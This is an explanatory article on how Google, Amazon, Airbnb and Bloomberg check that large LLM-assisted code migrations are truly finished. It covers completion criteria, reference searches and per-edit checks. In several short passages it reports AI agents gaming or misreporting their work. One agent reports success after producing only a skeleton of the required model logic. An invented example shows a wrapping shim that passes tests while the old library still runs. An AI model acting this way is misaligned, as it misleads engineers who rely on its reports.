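# How Google, Amazon and Airbnb check that an LLM-driven code migration is finished

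## The published migrations and why completion is hard to judge

A code migration changes existing software to use a new library, language version, data type, framework or processor, either in place of an old one or alongside it. The software should still do the same things for its users. Firms migrate because an old component has reached some limit. Its makers may have stopped maintaining it, or it may run badly on newer machines. Google undertook one migration because some of its systems labelled records with 32-bit integers, which stop at 2,147,483,647, and a system that keeps adding records can run out of numbers.

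One engineer can migrate a small program in an afternoon, but in a large one old and new code run side by side for months or years. Code that still uses the old library, type or framework after the new one is available is a legacy path. The firm has to keep and patch the old component until the last legacy path is gone.

Google, Amazon and Airbnb have published accounts of large code migrations in which they used a large language model, a program trained on text and code that can generate both. All three report that the work went much faster than it would have by hand. It is harder to tell how they established that the migrations were finished, partly because ordinary software engineering checks cover one change at a time.

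### How a large firm changes its code

In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), Christopher, Crossan and colleagues at Google describe how code is normally changed there. The company keeps billions of lines of code in one shared store, a "monorepo". Files in its directories name the code owners, the people or teams who must approve changes to that part of the code. To make a change, an engineer edits the files and then builds the software, using a tool (Bazel, at Google) that turns source files into programs a machine can run. The build fails if, for example, one file passes a date to a function that accepts only numbers.

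The test suite runs after the build. It is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Building and testing are automatic checks because a change passes or fails them without anyone's judgement. The engineer bundles the edits into a code change (a "changelist" at Google, a "pull request" at many other firms) and sends it to the code owners to read. Once they approve it, the change enters the shared store. It reaches users at the next rollout, when the firm releases the changed software to the machines that do its real work. Firms often roll out a risky change in stages so that they can catch a fault before it affects everyone, and Google's engineers can return a service to its previous release if something goes wrong.

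Migrations strain this routine because they involve so many changes. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* that the 595 code changes in Google's move from 32-bit to 64-bit IDs involved 306 reviewers from 149 teams in 12 time zones. For work on this scale, Google has a tool called Rosie that splits one large change by code owner into hundreds or thousands of small ones and manages the testing and review of each. When the risk is low, a central group can approve the whole batch without asking the individual teams.

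This process doesn't require anyone to check that the whole migration is complete. A successful build shows that the edited files compile together, and passing tests show that the tested code behaves as the test writers expected. But a file that nobody has edited never comes up for review. If it still uses the old library, it will continue to build and pass its tests as long as that library is available.

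### Why the firms turned to language models

Programmers have long automated repetitive edits, either with search-and-replace patterns or with tools that apply hand-written rules to the structure of the code. Both work well when the old code looks much the same everywhere, but it varies in a codebase with thousands of authors. In an earlier migration at Google, developers took around two years to migrate a single ID by searching for patterns and editing the code by hand. The searches matched places that needed no change and missed others that did. Ziftci and colleagues argue that it is impractical to predict all the ways developers had written such code, and that rules to cover them would take too much work to write and maintain.

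A language model takes an instruction in ordinary English together with a whole file. In one example from the ID work, the model enlarged an ID in a test and also changed the same number in a database query a few lines below. A rule about integer types would have missed the query because the test held it as plain text. Nearly the same instruction worked for both Java and C++.

*Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, by Covey-Brandt, describes Airbnb's move from Enzyme to React Testing Library, two frameworks for testing the components of web pages. Enzyme gives tests deep access to a component's internals, which no longer matched how developers test components, so engineers could not simply replace one framework's commands with the other's. They also could not delete the old tests without leaving large gaps in test coverage, the share of code that runs when the tests run. Airbnb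 had expected the conversion to take a year and a half of engineering time by hand, and finished it in six weeks.

Fixed tooling still handles much of the work. Google's migration from x86 processors to Arm, a different processor design, consisted largely of small edits to configuration files, and Rosie generated 31,984 of the 38,156 code changes that Christopher and colleagues analysed. They built CogniPort to repair the build and test failures that a fixed procedure could not. CogniPort is an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task by itself, editing files and running tools. The Arm case is therefore better evidence about managing a huge migration than about the quality of code from a language model.

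### A migration that only looks finished

A small invented example shows how the ordinary checks can pass while the old library stays in use. Joda-Time is a Java library for handling dates and times, and java.time is the newer library that comes with Java itself. Suppose a firm wants to stop using Joda-Time, and one of its methods works out when an invoice falls due:

```java
import org.joda.time.LocalDate;

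final class Invoices {
    static LocalDate dueDate(LocalDate issued) {
        return issued.plusDays(30);
    }
}
```

A language model, or a hurried engineer, "migrates" the method like this:

```java
import java.time.LocalDate;

final class Invoices {
    static LocalDate dueDate(LocalDate issued) {
        return DateConverter.toJavaTime(
            DateConverter.toJoda(issued).plusDays(30));
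    }
}
```

The converter sits in another file:

```java
import java.time.LocalDate;

final class DateConverter {
    static org.joda.time.LocalDate toJoda(LocalDate d) {
        return new org.joda.time.LocalDate(
            d.getYear(), d.getMonthValue(), d.getDayOfMonth());
    }

    static LocalDate toJavaTime(org.joda.time.LocalDate d) {
        return LocalDate.of(
            d.getYear(), d.getMonthOfYear(), d.getDayOfMonth());
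    }
}
```

The method now accepts and returns java.time dates, and the file imports the new library. The code builds, and a test that gives the method an invoice dated 1 March and expects 31 March will pass. Searching the file for "org.joda.time" will find nothing. But Joda-Time still does the arithmetic, and removing it from the project would make the build fail in `DateConverter`.

The proper migration only requires changing the import line. The body of the original method can stay the same because java.time also has a `plusDays` method. Tests that check only the due date cannot distinguish the proper version from the wrapped one, however many are added, because both versions return the same date.

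`DateConverter` is a shim, a wrapper or conversion function that lets old and new code work together. Changing the types in `dueDate` breaks all other code that still passes it a Joda-Time date. A converter lets a team move those callers a few at a time, which is why Google's engineers used conversion functions in their real Joda-Time migration. The shim becomes a problem when somebody marks the file as done and nobody returns to remove it. Christopher and colleagues make the same point about software that translates old machine code for a new chip. They write that it can temporarily support rarely used programs, but that a firm must eventually phase it out, as Apple plans to do with its Rosetta translator in 2027. Google's Arm team recompiled its programs from source instead of using a translator.

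The program in the invoice example still gives the right answer, but an unfinished migration can also leave code that builds and gives a wrong one. Ziftci and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary toy shop whose program reads the first binary digit of a toy's ID to tell whether the toy dates from after 2024. That digit is at position 31 in a 32-bit number and position 63 in a 64-bit number. The helper method that reads the digit already accepts 64-bit numbers, so if the migration changes the ID's type but leaves the 31 in place, the program still compiles but reads the wrong digit. A test could expose this fault, but only if it used IDs too large for the old type.

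Migrated code can also be missing whole pieces. In *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX*, Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite models from one Google machine-learning framework to another. All the migrated code built, but a single agent given long written guidance often reported success after producing only a skeleton of the model's required logic.

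### The published cases

Google accounts for six of the eight main cases. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers four of them: the wider IDs, the replacement of Joda-Time, the upgrade of Java tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 (a testing library), and the removal of experiment flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users during a trial. The other two, the Arm and JAX migrations, each have a technical paper and a summary on the Google Cloud blog. The Arm post is *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025), and the JAX post is *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026).

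Amazon has published much less about its method. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a post that the company had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, puts the number at "tens of thousands" of applications. AWS sells the coding assistant that did the work, and the post ends with directions for trying it.

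| Migration | Date of account | Scope | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 32-bit to 64-bit IDs | April 2025 | 39 IDs and 595 code changes over twelve months | Peer-reviewed industry paper by Ziftci and colleagues |
| Google: JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | January 2025 | 5,359 files | Peer-reviewed industry paper, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* |
| Google: Joda-Time to java.time | January 2025 | Still under way at the time of the account | The same paper |
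| Google: experiment flags | January 2025 | Flags left in the code by past experiments | The same paper |
| Google: x86 to Arm | October 2025 | 38,156 code changes; about 30,000 software packages, later about 60,000 | Preprint by Christopher and colleagues, with a later peer-reviewed edition; company blog by Ranganathan and Dobson |
| Google: TensorFlow to JAX | March and May 2026 | Six YouTube models in the test set | Preprint by Nikolov and colleagues; company blog by Rogers and Ranganathan |
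| Amazon: Java 8 or 11 to Java 17 | August 2024 | More than half of production Java systems | Executive's post, quoted by Willison; company blog by AWS |
| Airbnb: Enzyme to React Testing Library | Undated; pipeline built in 2024 | Nearly 3,500 test files | Company blog by Covey-Brandt |

An update to Ranganathan and Dobson's post, headed December 2026, gives the larger Arm figure and announces the peer-reviewed edition. By that count, the ported packages account for around 75% of the processor time on Google's servers, although the company has more than 100,000 packages in all. Google never planned to stop using x86, and its engineers found they could make good use of the Arm machines without porting everything.

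In each of these cases, the firm is describing its own work. Google's staff call their January 2025 paper an "experience report" and "not a research study", because they neither compared their method with others nor tested a hypothesis. Peer review can only partly verify such accounts, since outside reviewers can examine a paper's reasoning but cannot inspect a private codebase.

The figures also vary considerably in reliability. Counts of code changes are fairly reliable because engineers can take them from repository records. The Arm team, for instance, had marked its changes with a keyword and could extract them afterwards. Estimates of time saved are less reliable. The 50% saving in the ID work is an estimate by three developers who had also helped shape the tool with their feedback, as Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge. AWS calculated its saving from the number of software dependencies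 it had upgraded, counting a day or more of developer time for each.

A company blog can also make a larger claim than the paper it draws on. Nikolov and colleagues base their speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times on two models, which human experts had migrated in about 32 and 16 hours. On the company blog, Rogers and Ranganathan repeat the speed-up and add that work that once took several engineer-months now takes a few weeks. The two claims may refer to different amounts of work, but only the one in hours is backed by measurements, which cover the time it took to get a model ready for training. Many of the migrated models had not yet gone into production when the preprint appeared, so Nikolov and colleagues could not count the subtle errors that might show up there.

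## Deciding what counts as finished

A report that a migration is "finished" can refer to one edit, one application or the whole programme. In the invoice example, a reviewer first decides whether to accept the new version of `dueDate`. The team later decides whether its invoicing application no longer uses Joda-Time, and the answer depends on `DateConverter` and every other file in the application. To decide when it can stop maintaining Joda-Time, the firm also needs to know about applications the invoicing team has never seen.

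A build and a test run may be enough evidence to accept an edit. Before an application can be called migrated, someone has to search all its files for remaining uses of the old library. The same search has to cover the whole firm's code before the programme can end.

Different definitions of "finished" can give very different completion rates. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns at the financial data company to move about 8,600 repositories (separately stored projects) to newer build and packaging tools. The system opened 2,333 pull requests (proposed code changes), and the teams that owned the code had merged 729 of them by the end of June 2026. That is 31% of the pull requests but only about 8.5% of the repositories.

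Neither percentage gives the share of repositories that had migrated. A separate tool without a language model was converting one group of 1,877 C++ projects. In the Python campaign, teams turned down the pull requests for 51 repositories, but the owners of 34 of them later did the migration themselves. A Python package can also build and pass the system's checks, then fail when its owners deploy it because the model chose a wrong dependency. Bloomberg's tracker updates a repository's status when the change is merged, so a package could show as migrated before anyone has run it in production.

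### What the firms required

The table below lists the rules in the published accounts. An empty cell means the account gives no rule. The ID row comes from Ziftci and colleagues, the Arm row from Christopher and colleagues, the JAX row from Nikolov and colleagues, and the Airbnb row from Covey-Brandt. The other three Google rows come from *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, and the Amazon row combines several AWS pages.

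| Migration | An edit is acceptable when | A unit is migrated when | The programme can stop when | Progress at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: wider IDs | The file passes the automatic checks, and a developer and the code owners approve it | One ID: no location is outstanding | | 39 IDs in twelve months |
| Google: JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | The file builds, its tests pass and its owners approve it | | A "critical mass" of old tests has moved | 5,359 files in three months |
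| Google: Joda-Time to java.time | The files build, their tests pass and reviewers approve them | | | Many small and medium groups of files; work continuing |
| Google: experiment flags | The code builds, its tests pass and reviewers approve it | One flag: all references and dead code are gone | | No count |
| Google: x86 to Arm | Tests pass, and the code owners or a central group approve | One package: its production jobs may run on Arm machines | No figure; not every package needed porting | About 30,000 of over 100,000 packages |
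| Google: TensorFlow to JAX | The code builds and meets the condition set for that step | One model: the steps of its plan are complete | | Thousands of models still to migrate |
| Amazon: Java 8 or 11 to Java 17 | A developer accepts the proposed changes | One application: it compiles in Java 17 | | More than 50% of production applications in six months |
| Airbnb: Enzyme to React Testing Library | The file passes the check for its current step | One test file: it passes the last check | Every file on the list has moved | All of nearly 3,500 files |

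The firms explain how they accepted an edit in far more detail than how they decided a migration was finished. Google's January 2025 paper, for instance, reports that the ID migration is "on track to achieve our migration targets" but never states the targets.

Google's rule for a single ID is the most explicit in the table, and it says that the migration ends when the list of locations still to deal with is empty. Every night, the system searches for code that refers to the ID and updates this list. A developer examines each left-over location, which is one the automatic sorting could not classify, and may mark it as irrelevant. By the time the list is empty, a developer or an automatic rule has dealt with every location the search found, though many never needed an edit.

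Amazon's rule is less clear. AWS's *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation* calls an upgrade "successful" if the application compiles in Java 17 and "partially successful" if the tool changed the code but could not get it to compile. The tool also runs the application's existing tests, but the stated definition requires only that the application compile. AWS wrote these terms for users of its product and does not say whether Amazon applied them when it counted its own applications. At least some of those applications must have reached production, because AWS based its estimate of cost savings on the machines Amazon could remove after the upgrades.

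With a newer AWS product, the customer can set the rule. AWS's *Workflows* describes an optional command that the tool runs to validate its changes. For Python, it suggests `pytest`, which runs the project's tests, or `python -m py_compile`, which only checks that Python can compile a file. Code that returns wrong answers will pass the second check. If the customer gives no command, the tool tries to work out a suitable one.

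### Progress and speed

The progress figures in the table are poor guides to how much work remained. Airbnb migrated 75% of its files in the first four hours of bulk running and reached 97% after four days of improving its prompts and scripts. The last 3%, just under 100 files, took another week and had to be finished by hand.

Amazon's remaining applications may well be harder than the ones it upgraded first. A central team estimated how likely the tool was to succeed on each application and used those estimates to choose which to include in a campaign. AWS's *Three ways Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation accelerates Java upgrades* describes an earlier, more selective effort, in which a small team upgraded over 1,000 "carefully chosen" applications that had fewer than ten dependencies and needed few code changes. WorkLife (2024), a trade publication, reports that Jassy put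 the total at 30,000 applications on an earnings call, but that figure doesn't show how difficult the rest will be.

A percentage also depends on what the firm includes in the total. Christopher and colleagues report that automated changes raised the share of applications qualified for Arm from 4.8% to 59.6% within one release-management system. Google had ported roughly 30% of its packages company-wide. These figures can both be right because they cover different sets of software.

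Google's main measure of a migration's success is how much time AI saves. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* sets the target at 50% or more of the time for the whole job, including finding the code to change, reviewing the edits and rolling them out. This is a better test of usefulness than the share of code a model wrote, because a model that produces thousands of edits can still leave reviewers with too much to do. But it doesn't measure completion, so a team can hit the target with most of its migration still to do.

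The Joda-Time work did that. Technical leads estimated that the tool saved about 89% of the time on small groups of related files, well above the target. Some very large groups still needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers. For unfinished migrations like this one, Google asked experts to estimate the saving on a set of code changes and then extrapolated. If the small groups were also easier, the saving on the rest will be lower.

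### Whether the old code has to go

To retire an old component, a firm must remove every use of it, which can take a lot of work. A firm that plans to keep both the old and new versions, permanently or for a while, can reasonably require only that the new one works.

Google's flag cleanup has to use the stricter standard. After an experiment ends, the flag keeps one value permanently, but the program still checks it and still contains code for the other values. The program already worked before the cleanup, so showing that it works afterwards is little evidence that the cleanup is finished. The tool must delete the references to the flag, simplify the conditions that used it, remove the code that can no longer run and update the tests. Google then builds and tests the code and checks that no instance of the flag remains.

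AWS applies a similar standard in its catalogue of ready-made migrations. One of them replaces Log4j, a Java logging library, with another called SLF4J. The tool compiles the code, runs the tests and does a "residual import scan" for imports of the old library. Such a scan is useful, but it can miss a shim. In the invoice example, `DateConverter` writes out Joda-Time's full name each time it uses the library instead of importing it, so a scan that looks only at import lines would find nothing anywhere in the project.

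At the other extreme, Google's Arm programme added Arm beside x86, so a package that still runs on x86 is working as intended. But Christopher and colleagues define migration as reaching parity with x86 in performance, security and stability, which requires much more than getting the software to build. Google can also withdraw a program's migrated status later. If the program crashes more often on Arm than on x86, an automatic monitor stops it from running on Arm and tries again after 30 days.

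Google could leave some packages unported because it only needed enough software on Arm to keep the new machines busy. Its 50 largest internal users account for only about 60% of the computing, so porting just their software would have left machines underused.

The JAX migration also begins by adding code. In a sample plan published by Nikolov and colleagues, one step converts part of a TensorFlow model and puts the result in a separate JAX directory. The step is complete when the new file contains the JAX version, and the original stays in place. This is sensible while a team still depends on the old model, but Google wants JAX to become its standard framework, so someone will eventually have to retire the TensorFlow copy.

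For Amazon's upgrades, "old code" has a narrower meaning, because much of the code written for Java 8 is also valid in Java 17 and can stay. Amazon needs to stop running the old version of Java, and a successful build in the new version cannot show that it has. An upgraded application may also keep old libraries. AWS's *How Amazon Q Developer transforms code for Java language upgrades* (2026) explains that the tool makes only the changes the new Java version requires and leaves other library upgrades to a separate run.

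The JUnit case is less clear. Google instructed the model to remove the old imports, but the automatic checks Google describes are a build and a test run, and an untouched JUnit 3 file could pass both. Google aimed to move a critical mass of the tests and did not promise to move them all. Developers copy old tests when they write new ones, as Google notes in its paper. The number of JUnit 3 tests can therefore grow again as long as some remain.

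Airbnb had largely dealt with this problem before it brought in a language model. It adopted React Testing Library for all new component tests in 2020, so by 2024 the list of Enzyme files should only have been shrinking. Covey-Brandt reports that Airbnb replaced Enzyme but does not mention removing the Enzyme package. Removing it would have been a strong check, because any test that still imported it would have failed.

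### Four completion figures for one migration

Suppose a firm is moving 100 files from an old library to a new one. All 100 compile, 97 pass their tests, 90 no longer import the old library and 80 are running in production. The firm could truthfully report that the migration is 100%, 97%, 90% or 80% complete.

The 100% figure is the weakest of the four, because it shows only that the migration has not broken the build. The 97% figure adds evidence that the code behaves correctly where the tests check it. Engineers who want to delete the old library will care most about the 90% figure, because ten files still prevent them from deleting it. The 80% figure matters most to the people who run the service, because the old version of 20 files is still in use.

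These figures don't show how many files meet all four conditions. If the three files that fail their tests, the ten that import the old library and the 20 that are not in production are all different, 67 files would be fully migrated. The total could be as high as 80 if the 20 files outside production include all the others. The firm can find the true number only by recording which conditions each file meets.

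All four percentages are also correct only if there were just 100 files to migrate. If the original search missed another 25 that still use the old library, the share in production falls from 80% to 64%. Further checks on the original 100 files might never reveal the mistake.

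## Listing every place that must change

Nobody would check the 25 missing files in that example, so no check could fail on them. A firm can show that a migration is complete only if it has a list of every place that had to change. The list is easier to make when the old code has a recognisable name. A Java file that uses Joda-Time, for example, usually mentions `org.joda.time`, which someone can search for.

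A 32-bit ID is harder to find because in Java it is usually an `int`, the same type as a price or a page number. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) describes dozens of such IDs in Google's advertising systems, used in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files. This makes the ID migration the hardest published case for listing every place that must change, and Google has described it in the most detail.

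### Searching by name

In the two-year manual migration, Google's developers searched the code with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. Ziftci and colleagues illustrate the method with the imaginary toy shop, whose program labels each toy with a field called `toy_id`. The developers would have searched for names such as `getToyId` and `set_toy_id` in Java, C++ and Dart.

The toy-shop example has about 45 lines of Java, in one class that displays toys and another that tests it. Searching for `getToyId` and `setToyId` would return lines 5, 13, 27 and 39. Line 5 needs an edit because it stores the ID in an `int`. Line 27 sets a test toy's ID to −5, but a much larger number would make the test more useful.

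The search finds line 39, which passes a variable to `setToyId` and can stay as it is. But it misses lines 36 and 37, which calculate that variable from a random number below 100, so the test could go on using small IDs after the migration.

Line 13 contains the fault described earlier, where the program looks at position 31 of the ID but must look at position 63. The search returns the line because it contains `getToyId`, but the pattern does not flag the 31. The line also compiles unchanged, so a busy developer could easily read it without noticing the fault.

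The patterns also match code unrelated to the ID. For example, a search for `toy_id` will match an unrelated field called `toy_id_processed`, and someone has to look at each such match to rule it out.

### Following references from one field

The newer system uses Kythe, Google's index of the links between pieces of code. *Code Search* (Neubeck and St. John), a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, explains that Kythe uses build information to tell apart symbols with the same name. A developer can find where the program uses a particular field without getting matches for similarly named ones.

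The search begins with the ID's definition in a protocol buffer, a format Google uses to describe the data going into and out of its systems. A compiler turns the definition of `toy_id` into the Java methods `getToyId` and `setToyId` and their equivalents in other languages. Kythe's *Indexing Generated Code* describes how the generator can record which part of the definition each piece of generated code came from. Kythe uses that record to connect a call to `getToyId` with the `toy_id` field.

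One starting point can therefore lead to code in several languages, which matters because one of the 39 IDs required edits in five. Kythe may not cover them all equally well. *Scalable cross references across languages* (2017), the abstract of a talk at the Curry On conference, says that Google then had "different levels of support" for Python, Dart and several other languages.

The system starts from the field and finds its direct references, which in the toy shop are again lines 5, 13, 27 and 39. It then finds references to those references. This second step adds line 37, which supplies the value used on line 39, and the methods that contain the four lines. A third step adds line 36, the classes that contain those methods, and line 42, where a test calls the method that displays a toy.

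Google's two papers give different limits for this search. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, from January 2025, describes three rounds of searching from the starting field, which it calls the "seed". In their April 2025 paper, Ziftci and colleagues give a maximum distance of five, counting direct references as distance one. The papers may describe different versions of the system or count the steps differently.

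Some limit is necessary because each step adds code with a weaker connection to the ID. Ziftci and colleagues decided against data-flow analysis, which traces where a value comes from and where it goes, because it can take a lot of computing power and would have needed the kind of hand-written rules they wanted to avoid. Instead, they made a list that was too long and only roughly accurate, then gave the language model the whole file so it could also edit nearby lines.

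Nikolov and Taneja describe an earlier version that relied more on people. An expert engineer assembled the list with Kythe, text search and custom scripts, aiming to include slightly too much. Google's tool then added related files, such as tests and interfaces. Some files on these lists had already been migrated, so the tool used the model, prompted with a few examples, to check whether each file needed an edit.

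For Java files, the model's answers were 91% accurate, but that figure doesn't separate needless edits from files the model wrongly passed over. In the version Ziftci and colleagues describe, if the model labels one of its own edits unnecessary, the system discards the edit and marks the file for a developer to handle. A wrong answer at that point takes some of a developer's time, but the file stays on the list.

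### Sorting the list every night

Since the search deliberately finds too much, the system sorts the results into four categories:

- **Not-migrated** locations match a rule showing that they still need an edit.
- **Irrelevant** locations need no edit, according to either a rule or a developer.
- **Relevant** locations refer to the ID, but no rule has settled whether they need an edit.
- **Left-over** locations fit none of the other categories, so a developer has to examine them.

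Many of the rules are regular expressions. They work better here than in the manual migration because each one checks only a narrow property of a location Kythe has already found. For instance, a rule for tests checks whether the number passed to `setToyId` fits in 32 bits.

The table shows how the system sorts several lines of the toy-shop example. Ziftci and colleagues put none of the example's lines in the left-over category.

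| Line | What the code does | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Sets a test toy's ID to −5 | Not-migrated | The number fits in 32 bits |
| 27, after the edit | Sets the ID to a very large negative number | Irrelevant | The number no longer fits in 32 bits |
| 12 | Begins the method that checks a toy's age | Irrelevant | It is a method definition |
| 13 | Reads the ID and checks position 31 | Relevant | It uses the ID, and no rule has settled it |
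| 39 | Passes a variable to `setToyId` | Relevant | It uses the ID, and no rule has settled it |

The model attempts to edit the not-migrated and relevant locations. A developer decides whether each left-over location needs an edit and records the decision in the system's configuration. On its next run, the system moves that location to the not-migrated or irrelevant category. The January paper reports that many locations were ambiguous, so this review was a substantial part of the work.

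The nightly runs continue until no locations are left to change. The developers told Ziftci and colleagues that the updated list gave them a sense of progress. Repeating the search should also catch new code that uses the ID in the old way. Wright explains in *Large-Scale Changes*, another chapter of the Google book, that old uses reappear during a migration because people copy existing examples, submit work they began earlier or follow old habits.

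An empty list can miss uses added since the index was last updated. When Neubeck and St. John described the tools, Google's text search included new code within about ten seconds, but Kythe's index took hours to build and Google updated it once a day. If someone added a use of the ID one afternoon, it might not appear in Kythe until the next day.

Fixed rules produce the same list every night if the code hasn't changed. At Bloomberg, Corchero and colleagues tried using a language model to sort software packages into groups before migrating them, but gave up because the same package could land in different groups on different runs. In a nightly list, that inconsistency would make locations appear and disappear when nobody had touched the code. Ziftci and colleagues suggest future research on using a language model to choose the locations, and a team that tried it would have to solve this problem.

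### Emptying the list without changing the code

If a developer wrongly marks a location as irrelevant, it drops off the list with the old code still in place, and the next night's run will not add it back.

Code owners are unlikely to notice the mistake because they receive no edit to review. Ziftci and colleagues don't describe any separate check on these decisions. A second person ought to review them, ideally with a short written reason for each one.

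Line 27 shows why the category is hard to audit afterwards. Once someone has put a large number in the test, the rule marks the line as irrelevant, so the category mixes migrated code with code that never needed migrating and code that a developer may have dismissed too quickly.

Line 13 still reads the ID after someone has correctly changed the 31 to 63, and Ziftci and colleagues don't explain how such a line leaves the relevant category. If a developer has to mark it as irrelevant, the list depends on that developer noticing the number.

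An automatic rule can also be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake wherever it applies. Ziftci and colleagues say that the system assigns the irrelevant category only with "100% confidence", and they give class and method definitions as an example. That rule works for line 12, which takes a whole toy as its input, but a method that takes the ID itself as an `int` does need a new definition. If the rule covered that method, a Java build would normally expose the error, because Java does not allow a 64-bit number to go into a 32-bit variable without an explicit instruction. C++ often allows it, and the program may lose part of the number.

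### Files that have to change together

When Google moved its Java tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, the team already had a full list of the files to change. It could give them to the model without searching for references and measure progress by counting the files left. Someone would still need to search again before declaring JUnit 3 gone, in case new JUnit 3 tests had been added.

With Joda-Time, the harder problem was working out which files had to change together. Without a temporary converter, a method like `dueDate` has to change at the same time as every file that calls it, which can be a very large group.

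The team therefore used the dependencies between files to decide which ones to edit together, and considered which reviewers were available when choosing what to work on next. This was practical, since a finished edit is no use if nobody can approve it. But a team could submit every group that has an available reviewer and still have many others waiting, so it needs a separate count of the files that remain.

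### References the search can miss

The January paper describes links between files that the Joda-Time search could not detect. Some came from Guice, a Java library for dependency injection, in which a class declares what it needs and another part of the program supplies it at run time. An invoicing class might need today's date, while a separate configuration file determines where the date comes from. The two files may not refer to each other, so a search that follows references from one won't necessarily find the other.

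Suppose the team changes the invoicing class to require a java.time date but leaves the configuration supplying a Joda-Time one. Both files still compile. Guice matches each dependency to a supplier by type, so the program fails only when Guice looks for a supplier of the new date type. A test would catch the fault if it starts this part of the program, but not if it passes a date directly to the class.

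Dynamic typing hides links in a similar way. In Python, for example, a function can accept an object without declaring its type. If the function reads `item.id`, a tool that only examines the source code may not be able to tell whether the item is a toy or a customer. Wright reports that this makes large automatic changes harder in Python, Ruby and JavaScript than in languages with declared types.

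The ID search could also miss places that had to change. The January paper mentions IDs written as text, which might appear in a database query or a settings file with no link to the original field, and C++ macros, which are short pieces of code expanded before compiling. The model can correct an ID in a text string if it is already editing that file, but it is never given a settings file that isn't on the list.

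The distance limit can also hide a fault. Suppose a program passes a toy's ID through several methods to a report writer, six steps from the original field. The report writer converts the ID back to 32 bits to fit an old file format. This code still compiles after the migration, but toy 10,000,000,001 appears in the report as toy 1,410,065,409.

Google relied mainly on tests to catch references beyond the limit. Its testing system runs every test that depends on a changed file, as Wright explains, so it can find a fault in code that the migration never touched. But a test can find this fault only if it uses a large ID. The migration put large IDs into the tests on its list. The report writer's own tests may not be on that list, and could still use toy number 12 and pass. A test that sent a large ID all the way through to the report could expose the fault.

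Google also released some changes slowly so that its engineers could watch for harmful effects. According to Ziftci and colleagues, only two of the 39 IDs needed a slow release, because their effects could spread across several teams. Those two required edits in 418 and 392 files. Another ID required edits in 350 files and four languages but was not released slowly, so any reference that its search had missed could only have been found in tests or ordinary use.

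For Bloomberg's Python migration, Corchero and colleagues also compared the libraries named in the source code with logs of those that programs had loaded in production. The logs included plug-ins loaded at run time that the source search had missed, and the system flagged the projects that loaded them for extra care. The comparison also showed that some libraries named in the code might be needed only for tests, or not at all.

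Corchero and colleagues consider this information essential for packaging migrations, but they did not run a controlled comparison with and without it. They also list both of Google's papers among the work that did not use production data in this way. Production logs include only code that ran during the recording period, so a program that runs once a year to prepare a tax report could be missing from eleven months of logs.

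Neither method has a published miss rate. Google's developers said they were highly satisfied with the accuracy of the references they had to investigate, but Ziftci and colleagues don't report how many locations the search found or how many relevant references it missed. Google could have tested the search on the ID it had already migrated by hand. Developers had spent two years finding the places that used that ID, and running the search on an old copy of the code would have shown how many of those places it could find.

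## Checking each edit to production code

Once a file is on the list, Google's system sends the whole of it to the model, with comments on the lines that probably need work. The model replies with the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. Ziftci and colleagues list six checks that an edited file must pass before a developer reviews it:

1. The model returned a complete response.
2. The edit changes more than spaces and line breaks.
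3. The edited file parses, and its syntax tree differs from the original's.
4. The model compares the file before and after the edit and confirms that the change was necessary.
5. The code builds.
6. The regression tests, which check that existing features still work, all pass.

An edit has to pass all six checks, so a different order would let through much the same edits but use more computing. Comparing the spaces in two files takes almost no computing, but a build may have to compile many other files, and a test run can include every test that depends on the edited file. The system also makes three attempts at each file, so a thousand files can produce 3,000 edits. It skips the build and the tests for any edit that fails an early check.

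### Edits that change nothing

The first check mostly catches problems with the service. The model's server may be down, the team may have used up its allowance, or the file may be too long for the model to read at once. An easy file can fail during an outage, and a response that passes can still be nonsense.

The second and third checks catch edits that change the text of a file but not the program. In one of Ziftci and colleagues' examples, the model split a line that creates a test toy over several lines but left the ID unchanged. The second check rejects this edit because it changes only whitespace. In another example, the model inserted the comment `/* toyId */` before an unchanged ID. This edit adds more than whitespace, so it passes the second check, but the third rejects it because it doesn't change the syntax tree, a structured description of the program's statements and expressions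 that leaves out comments.

The third check also rejects a file that doesn't parse, perhaps because the model dropped a bracket. But any file that parses will pass if there is a real difference between the trees, so the model could rename one variable, leave every ID at 32 bits and still pass. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* suggests using the same technique more strictly, by comparing the trees to see whether the model changed methods it should have left alone.

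### Using the model to check its own edit

The fourth check is meant to catch edits to places on Google's list that didn't need changing, but it can pass a necessary edit that is wrong or incomplete. If a file has five places to change and the model changes one, that edit still counts as necessary. None of the other checks compares the edit with the full set of suggested lines either, so a half-migrated file can pass all six if it builds and its tests pass. Google relies on the next night's search to put the remaining places back on the list. Bloomberg's Python pipeline checks for some leftovers straight away. Corchero and colleagues wrote seven fixed rules based on mistakes they had seen repeatedly, and one of them catches old configuration that the model left in place.

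Bloomberg never lets the model validate a change. As its models improved, Corchero and colleagues let them do more of the editing but kept all the checking in ordinary code, because a mistake that slipped past a check could harm hundreds of repositories. Google does use a model for its fourth check, but this isn't very dangerous. If the model wrongly answers "Yes", the edit still has to build and pass the tests, and if it wrongly answers "No", a developer only loses some time.

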